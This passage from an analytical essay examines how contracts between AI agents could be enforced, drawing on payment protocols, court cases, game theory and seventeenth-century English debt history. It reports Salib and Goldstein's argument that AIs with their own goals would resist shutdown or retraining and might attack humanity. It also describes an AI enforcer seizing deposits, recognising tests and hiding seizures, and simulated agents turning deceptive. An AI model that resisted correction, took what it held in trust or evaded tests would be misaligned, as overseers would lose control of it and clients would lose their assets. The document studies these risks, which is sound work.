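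Payment systems for agents produce records of this kind, such as the signed authorizations in x402. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds signed documents called mandates. One type records what the buyer asked the agent to get, and another records the buyer's approval of specific items at a specific price.

| Point in dispute | What the signatures show | What they leave open |
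|---|---|---|
| Did the buyer permit the purchase? | The instructions or items that the buyer's key signed | Whether someone else was using the key |
| Did the agent agree to pay? | A payment of a stated amount | Whether a hidden instruction caused it |
| Who owns the key? | Nothing, unless a bank or register has linked it to a person | Whom to sue |
| Did the seller do the work properly? | Nothing | Whether the work met the contract |

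Signatures therefore help a court most with the terms and the payment, which are usually the easiest parts of a contract to prove. They would not help the company show that the billing agent's code was muddled.

### Where the owner is out of reach

A court can't make an owner pay if nobody can identify the owner. The Uniform Act's commentary gives the example of a visitor who uses a website without identifying herself or agreeing to anything, and concludes that there may be no legal relationship. When two agents pay each other from unnamed cryptocurrency accounts, the record shows the payment but not who made it. Even a named owner can be a company with almost no assets. Such a company is judgment-proof, because creditors can usually reach only the company's own assets.

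The claimant also has to prove the case. Moffatt had to show that each claim was more likely true than not, and had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. If an agent does careless work, its partner may have no such record, and a court may be unable to verify the quality of the work even with a record.

Courts are also slow and expensive compared with the deals agents make. Moffatt waited 454 days from applying for the refund to the ruling. An agent that closed one deal a minute would make more than 650,000 in that time. The delay does limited harm if the owner can still pay, because a court can add interest, as the tribunal did. But an owner who expects to lose could use that time to move the money. Small claims may never reach a court. Moffatt's filing fee was hundreds of times larger than the average x402 payment that Ling and colleagues counted, which was 32 cents.

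Deals across borders also raise the question of whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates, including the places where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where the people it affects live. The Uniform Act treats a message as sent from the sender's place of business, wherever the computer is, which helps only if the sender has a known place of business. A claimant who wins then needs a court with power over the owner's assets. Moffatt could have enforced the award through the Provincial Court of British Columbia. If the owner's assets were all abroad, the claimant would have to ask a foreign court to recognize the ruling.

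Agents can reduce some of these problems by refusing to deal with unidentified owners, demanding a deposit, or agreeing in advance on a court. These precautions work as long as the owner controls the agent and the agent's behavior depends on what the owner stands to lose.

### An agent that does not fear its owner's loss

Damages affect an agent only through its owner, who has to pay them and may respond by retraining the agent, restricting it or shutting it down. An agent with goals of its own might keep breaking contracts if the owner's losses did not affect those goals, and it might resist correction by the owner.

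Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that holding people accountable will stop working once AI systems can operate without human oversight. They consider systems that have goals people don't share, can plan strategically, and are powerful enough that they might win a conflict with humanity but can't be sure of it. The owner of such a system has a reason to replace it. For example, a system whose goals overlap 80% with the owner's is worth much more to the owner than one with a 40% overlap. The existing system has a reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals after being shut down. Threatening to punish it adds little deterrence because it already expects to be shut down.

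They model this conflict as a game between humans and AIs. "Attacking" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Humans' payoffs are listed first.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court or plaintiff left.

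Salib and Goldstein also doubt that promising to treat AIs well would be enough. Suppose humans keep control of the AIs but give them part of the 5,000. The AIs need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Any share between 1,000 and 2,000 satisfies both. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no share satisfies both. Humans could also take back the concession later, since they give something up every time they honor it.

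### Contract rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI could then offer to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and sue if the customer took the formula without paying. Today the customer could refuse to pay without penalty, and the AI's owner could take any payment the customer did make.

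In their model of a single trade, each side gets 3 if both perform. If only one performs, the cheater gets 5 and the victim 0. If a court handles the cheating, each ends with 2, because the cheater has to pay compensation and legal costs. Both sides therefore perform. An attack yields 5,000 but ends trade, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the attack would yield.

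They leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth γ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the parties would have to value a trade a year away at least about 80% as much as one today. They could be less patient if trades were more valuable or more frequent.

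Peace also depends on what each side expects. Salib and Goldstein say that contract rights can make cooperation the dominant strategy, but in their own table, a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by trading. Let V be the value of continued trade to each side, and p the chance that the other side will trade peacefully. Trading yields pV on average, and attacking yields 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p). Trading is better if

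p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

If V is 10,000, each side only needs to believe that peace is about 17% likely. If V is 6,000, each side needs to believe it is 50% likely, and if V is barely above 5,000, each side needs to be almost certain of it. Large gains from trade make peace much easier to sustain, but the rights alone don't guarantee it.

The argument also requires that people keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think AIs may eventually do every task better than people, but that trade could continue because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billing, so she does better by paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something it values more. If it were short of energy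 instead, people would compete with it for the resource it needed most. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the energy.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could copy itself or become many times more capable within a few years.

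### Could a court bind both sides?

A contract between a person and an AI is useful to the person only if a court can enforce it against the AI. A court cannot take anything from an AI that owns nothing, so Salib and Goldstein regard property rights as a precondition for giving AIs enforceable duties. Even if an AI has savings, the court has to find and seize them, which could be difficult if the AI has many copies and accounts.

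Another objection is that an AI with rights would gain power. It could buy computing time one contract at a time until it no longer needed to trade. The model leaves this out because the payoffs from attacking stay the same however many trades the AI has made. Salib and Goldstein reply in part by limiting the rights. They would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, because a sudden gain in ability would change the payoffs and undermine the bargain. They would also deny AIs a right to reproduce without oversight and a right to comprehensive privacy, which could hide new capabilities. Enforcing these limits would mean detecting violations by the systems best able to conceal them. The argument excludes AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, since these might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking.

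Rights for AI systems could also weaken the remedy in Moffatt. Air Canada's defense failed because its chatbot was not a separate legal entity. If an AI could be a separate legal entity, a company might assign its risky promises to an AI with no money and deny responsibility. To prevent this, a legislature that granted contract rights to AI systems would have to keep owners liable for the agents they deploy, or require each agent to hold enough money to cover its promises.

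### Training agents to follow the law

Kolt and colleagues suggest designing AI systems to follow the law themselves, which they call legal alignment. An agent selling a product would avoid making fraudulent claims, as a human seller must, whether or not the fraud statute applies to software. Legal alignment does not require giving AI systems any rights.

Under the contract with the 1.5 fine, a law-abiding agent could still defect, because contract law commonly lets a party that breaks its promise pay damages instead of performing. But it would pay the 1.5 without being sued. It could no longer defect and refuse to pay, the option that made the contract worthless, so cooperating would again be its best choice. The same would be true of a debt of 32 cents, which nobody would go to court over.

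Legal alignment could also help agents interpret incomplete contracts. Kolt and colleagues propose adapting the methods judges use to apply old rules to new cases. They also see agency law, which governs people who act for others, as a model for AI systems. Agency law sets out when an agent should ask for instructions and when it may delegate work, which matters when one AI agent hires another. They argue that laws made democratically have a legitimacy that a company's own rules for its model lack.

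According to Kolt and colleagues, current AI systems are not generally designed to comply with the law, and most tests measure how well a model performs legal tasks, not whether it obeys legal rules. Legal concepts such as intent may not fit software. An agent would also have to work out which country's law applies to each action.

Mentioning a small fine made Gemini 3 Flash less likely to follow a regulation. In Sajja and colleagues' tests, the models earned less when told not to be the first to break a contract, so an owner could profit by using a less law-abiding agent.

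Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound for safe conduct and say it can't replace regulation that holds people liable for the harm their systems cause. Liability gives owners a reason to choose law-abiding agents, and such agents keep the small or hidden promises that courts would never hear about. Liability and law-abiding agents both protect a contract only as long as the law does, because an agent trained to obey the law would presumably obey a new law that canceled its debts.

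## Enforcers strong enough to seize what they protect

A state that can cancel an agent's debts by law can also cancel its own. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that every market economy faces a dilemma, because traders need a government strong enough to enforce their contracts, but a government that strong can also confiscate their wealth. His answer is limited government, meaning political institutions that make the state's promise to respect people's rights believable.

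The dilemma also applies to a company that holds two AI agents' deposits. The company could take the deposits it was meant to protect, which is called expropriation, and it needs some reason not to.

### The price of an honest enforcer

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once a round, and each leaves a deposit of 1.5 with an enforcer. The enforcer can return the deposits according to how the agents played, or it can keep all 3 units. For its services, it charges the pair a fee of f per round in advance. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next round's income compared with this round's. If the agents never use it again after a seizure, it loses future fees worth δf + δ²f + … = δf/(1 − δ). It therefore stays honest if

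δf/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.

At δ = 0.9, the future fees are worth 9f, so a fee of f = 1/3 is enough. The contract raises the pair's combined reward from −4 to −2 per round, so the agents will not pay more than 2 per round.

| Weight on the next round (δ) | Smallest fee that keeps the enforcer honest | Share of the contract's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 38% |
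| 0.6 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 150% |

Below δ = 0.6, no fee that the agents can afford keeps the enforcer honest.

An enforcer that holds larger deposits needs higher fees to stay honest. If the billing agent had to deposit 100 because it could sell its customer's records, the enforcer would need a fee of about 11 per job at δ = 0.9, while careful work on the job creates a gain of only 2. More clients don't solve this, because the fees the enforcer would lose by cheating and the deposits it could seize grow in the same proportion.

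### Agents that keep coming back

The calculation assumes that both agents stop dealing with the enforcer after a seizure, which may not be in their interest. Suppose there is no other enforcer, and this one charges 1/3 and keeps both deposits with probability 1/4 each round. Defecting lowers an agent's expected refund by 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, which is more than the 1 it gains, so both agents cooperate. Each gets −1 from the game, pays 1/6 toward the fee and loses an average of 0.375 to seizures, or about −1.54 in total. Without the enforcer, each would get −2, so two selfish agents would keep using it despite the seizures.

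The agents also have to find out about the seizure. Missing deposits are easy to notice, but an enforcer could disguise the seizure, for instance by blaming a software fault or a third party. If the agents discover the seizure and leave with probability d, the fee needed at δ = 0.9 rises from 1/3 to 1/(3d). They can afford this only if d is at least 1/6.

### The king's debts

Kings who borrowed money faced a similar choice between taking a large sum once and keeping a source of income. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), a study of seventeenth-century England, points out that a ruler who repays can borrow again, but that this incentive often fails in wartime. A king who may lose his throne cares little about next year's loans, so his δ falls. The incentive can also fail when a better source of money appears. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth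 of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale.

The Stuart kings, who ruled England from 1603, regularly spent more than they collected and borrowed by threatening lenders. In 1617 the Crown raised about £96,000 in London for one year at 10%. It paid that year's interest but kept the principal, then insisted on renewing the loan every year without paying more interest. It cut the rate to 8% in 1624 and repaid the loan only in 1628. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, which bankrupted a number of them.

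The courts gave lenders little protection, because the king paid the judges and could dismiss them. Two chief justices, Coke and Crew, lost their posts after ruling against the Crown.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary. North and Weingast argue that the settlement that followed made the Crown's promises believable in several ways:

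- The Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the wealthy people whose property was at risk.
- The king could no longer dismiss judges at will.
- Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan.
- The Bank of England, founded in 1694, managed the government's loans. If the government missed its interest payments, the Bank would have to stop paying out, and the government would lose access to the money.
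- Parliament provided enough tax revenue to remove much of the Crown's motive for seizing property.

Parliament could have taken the Crown's place in confiscating property. North and Weingast think it did not because the Crown had to propose any spending before Parliament could approve it, independent courts could resist both Crown and Parliament, and the ruling party's supporters wanted limited government.

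Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to trust the government, since heavier borrowing would otherwise have pushed the rate up.

### Did lenders believe the new promises?

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, dispute the evidence on interest rates. They found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and moved with Dutch rates. Britain did not borrow at lower rates than countries with weaker property protection. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

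The eventual fall can also be explained without a change in the government's willingness to pay. *Fiscal capacity and the risk of sovereign debt after the Glorious Revolution* (Seghezza, 2015) attributes it to a large increase in excise duties (taxes on goods) in the early eighteenth century, which would have reassured lenders by making the government better able to pay.

On the other side, Li (2019), in *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market*, studied debt on which the Crown had stopped payment in 1672. When Parliament authorized new payments, the debt's yield, the return buyers demanded, fell below its level in the years when Charles II was paying interest.

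*Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) argues that interest rates are a poor test of whether lenders trusted the king. Charging an unreliable king more gives him a stronger reason to default, so lenders mainly protect themselves by lending less and for shorter periods. Figures for long-term government debt support this. England had none until 1693, then £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715.

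Cox disagrees with North and Weingast about which reforms worked, and gives more credit to time limits on taxes. Parliament first granted William the customs revenue for six months, then for another six, and then for one, four and five years. Cox estimates that Parliament could threaten to end revenue worth about 69% of William and Mary's annual income, compared with 7% of James II's.

The growth in debt is the stronger evidence that the reforms mattered. The war with France explains why the government wanted so much money, but not why people lent it. Still, England adopted many reforms at about the same time, so we cannot determine from this case how much each one contributed.

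### Dividing an enforcer's power

AI agents could copy the English approach and divide an enforcer's power, for example by requiring several keys to approve a payment from the account that holds the deposits. Suppose three keyholders split the fee f equally, and thieves would split the deposits equally. If theft takes k keys, each thief gains 3/k but loses future fees worth 9 × f/3 = 3f at δ = 0.9, so the keyholders stay honest if f is at least 1/k.

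| Keys needed to pay out | Dishonest holders needed to steal | Dishonest holders needed to block payment | Fee needed if holders can conspire freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

Even if all three keys are required, the fee is the same as for a single enforcer. Dividing the keys helps because conspiring is difficult and some holders may be honest whatever they are paid. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two of the three are dishonest is 2.8%. If the holders were three copies of one AI model, their failures would probably coincide and the risk would stay close to 10%.

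Requiring every key is the safest arrangement against theft but also the easiest to block, because one holder can refuse to sign until the agents pay a ransom. Vetoes can stop an enforcer from taking money, but they can't make it pay. Cox makes a similar point about public debt. If the taxes set aside for a loan fall short, repaying it takes a new law, and either the Crown or Parliament can cause a default by withholding consent.

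### Limiting reach and making exit possible

Agents can also limit how much money the enforcer can seize. If the pair paid 12 rounds of deposits in advance, the enforcer could take 36 units, and the fee needed at δ = 0.9 would be 4, twice the gain from the contract. Paying the deposit one round at a time keeps the fee at 1/3. If the deposits are held in an escrow program that can send money only to the two agents, the enforcer can profit only by taking a bribe from one of them.

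Being able to switch to another enforcer protects agents. The pair that tolerated seizures every fourth round would switch at once to a rival that charged the same fee and stole nothing. Weingast argues that federalism, which divides power between central and regional governments, protected markets in England and the United States and supported China's growth in the years before he wrote. A region that confiscates wealth can lose businesses to its neighbors. However, agents that leave do not recover what the enforcer has already taken, and the threat of leaving does little to deter an enforcer that no longer cares about future fees.

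Leaving an enforcer also hurts the agents when they have no other enforcer to turn to. Cox describes how Parliament dealt with a similar problem. Its threat to cut off the king's money in the middle of a war was hard to believe, because doing so could have lost the war. Parliament gradually established that it could instead force out the ministers responsible for a policy. Agents that depend on one escrow service would lose less by replacing a dishonest keyholder than by abandoning the service, provided the rules let them replace one.

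Someone then has to watch the people who choose and remove keyholders. In one of Hurwicz's examples, a first guard watches a treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This works if being watched is enough to keep a guard honest, but the three guards can still conspire to share the treasure.

He also described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up the chain of command. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation that advanced their own careers. Voters can play a similar role by removing a corrupt official. In both cases, somebody outside the conspiracy gained by exposing it. An enforcement system for AI agents could create the same incentive by rewarding anyone who proves that a keyholder cheated, as long as the keyholders don't control the reward.

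### Ledgers and root keys

A blockchain's community can seize assets by rewriting the ledger, as Ethereum's did after the theft from The DAO. A rewrite takes many people and happens in public, so d is close to 1, which discourages abuse. An agent whose deposit the majority has taken can keep using the old ledger, but its deposit there is worth little if nobody else values that ledger's currency.

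A chip manufacturer's power is harder to see. Whoever holds the root keys for hardware attestation could forge attestations, and a cheated agent might blame its partner instead. d is then low, so the necessary fee is unaffordable. Changing manufacturers is also slow and expensive, because few companies make advanced chips and the machines stay in use for years.

A partner could require each program to run on chips from two rival manufacturers, so that a forger would need both companies' keys. This divides power as the three keyholders do. It offers less protection if one government can order both companies to cooperate.

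### A constitution for agent economies

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes dividing power throughout an economy of AI agents. The "logic monopoly" of the title is an agent's ability to plan its work, carry it out and evaluate the result with no outside check. Ruan would split these functions into three branches:

1. Legislation. Smart contracts set out the task and the limits on how agents may do it.
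2. Execution. Agents do the work inside attested enclaves.
3. Adjudication. Independent verifiers check the output and refer disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organization that makes decisions through a blockchain. This happens before anyone releases the result or takes an action that they can't reverse.

Agents deposit tokens and lose them if they break the rules. The design also puts overseers in separate institutions from the agents they oversee, to make the overseers harder for those agents to influence.

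Checking work before releasing it spares the customer from suing afterward. It also removes the most obvious conflict of interest, an agent grading its own work. But verifiers would find muddled code as hard to judge as a court would.

The proposal does less to restrain the enforcers. Separate branches protect people only if nobody can put pressure on all of them at once, but all three branches rely on the same blockchain and on attestation hardware, so someone who controlled either could interfere with all three. Stuart England also had a Parliament and law courts, but the king could dismiss judges and rule for years without Parliament.

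Adjudicators could also be bribed. If votes in the Judicial DAO followed token holdings, for example, a party to a large dispute could buy or borrow enough tokens to win it. Honest verdicts would then depend on a majority costing more than the dispute is worth. Ruan acknowledges that the framework needs more theoretical work on when participants would accept the DAO's decisions as legitimate.

Much of the evidence Ruan cites concerns misbehavior by ordinary agents. In one simulated economy, 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises without being explicitly rewarded for it. These agents accumulated wealth 234% faster than honest ones. This supports having some check on agents, but it doesn't show that Ruan's checks would work or that the agents doing the checking would be honest.

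Ruan illustrates the design by following a financial settlement across several currencies and legal systems, from the client's request to the final payment. This design-level case study can show how the parts should fit together, but not how many adjudicators would take a bribe. The work is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan belongs to the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain and token the design uses.

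### An AI system as the enforcer

Some enforcers in Ruan's design are AI agents that collect records of misconduct and help impose sanctions. An AI enforcer could check far more small agreements than a court, but the fee model may not describe its incentives.

A fee paid to the AI's owner gives the owner a reason to keep the system honest, but it gives the AI a reason to be honest only if the AI cares about the owner's income. Even an AI that valued the fee for its own purposes might expect its owner to replace it with a newer model within months. As that date approached, the AI would have little future income to protect, so its δ would fall toward zero and no affordable fee would be enough.

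Growing capability could have a similar effect. An AI enforcer might need clients at first because their fees pay for its computing power. Once it had another source of computing power, or could buy one with the deposits it held, it would have less to lose if they left. An agreement that was safe when the agents signed it could become unsafe even if its terms stayed the same.

Another possibility is an enforcer like Hurwicz's intervenors, guardians whose own preferences rule out misconduct. Plato's *Republic* assumes that rulers can be like this, and one of its speakers calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. An AI trained to value honest enforcement would stay honest at any δ and would not need a fee high enough to outweigh the deposits. However, its clients would have to know that the training had worked, and they cannot yet learn that by reading the network's weights.

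Testing the enforcer with small deposits would provide some evidence of its honesty, but a dishonest enforcer that cares about the future would return small deposits and wait for large ones. Clients could make a test look like a real large deposit, but an enforcer capable enough to catch other agents cheating might recognize the test. It could also use the same abilities to hide a seizure.
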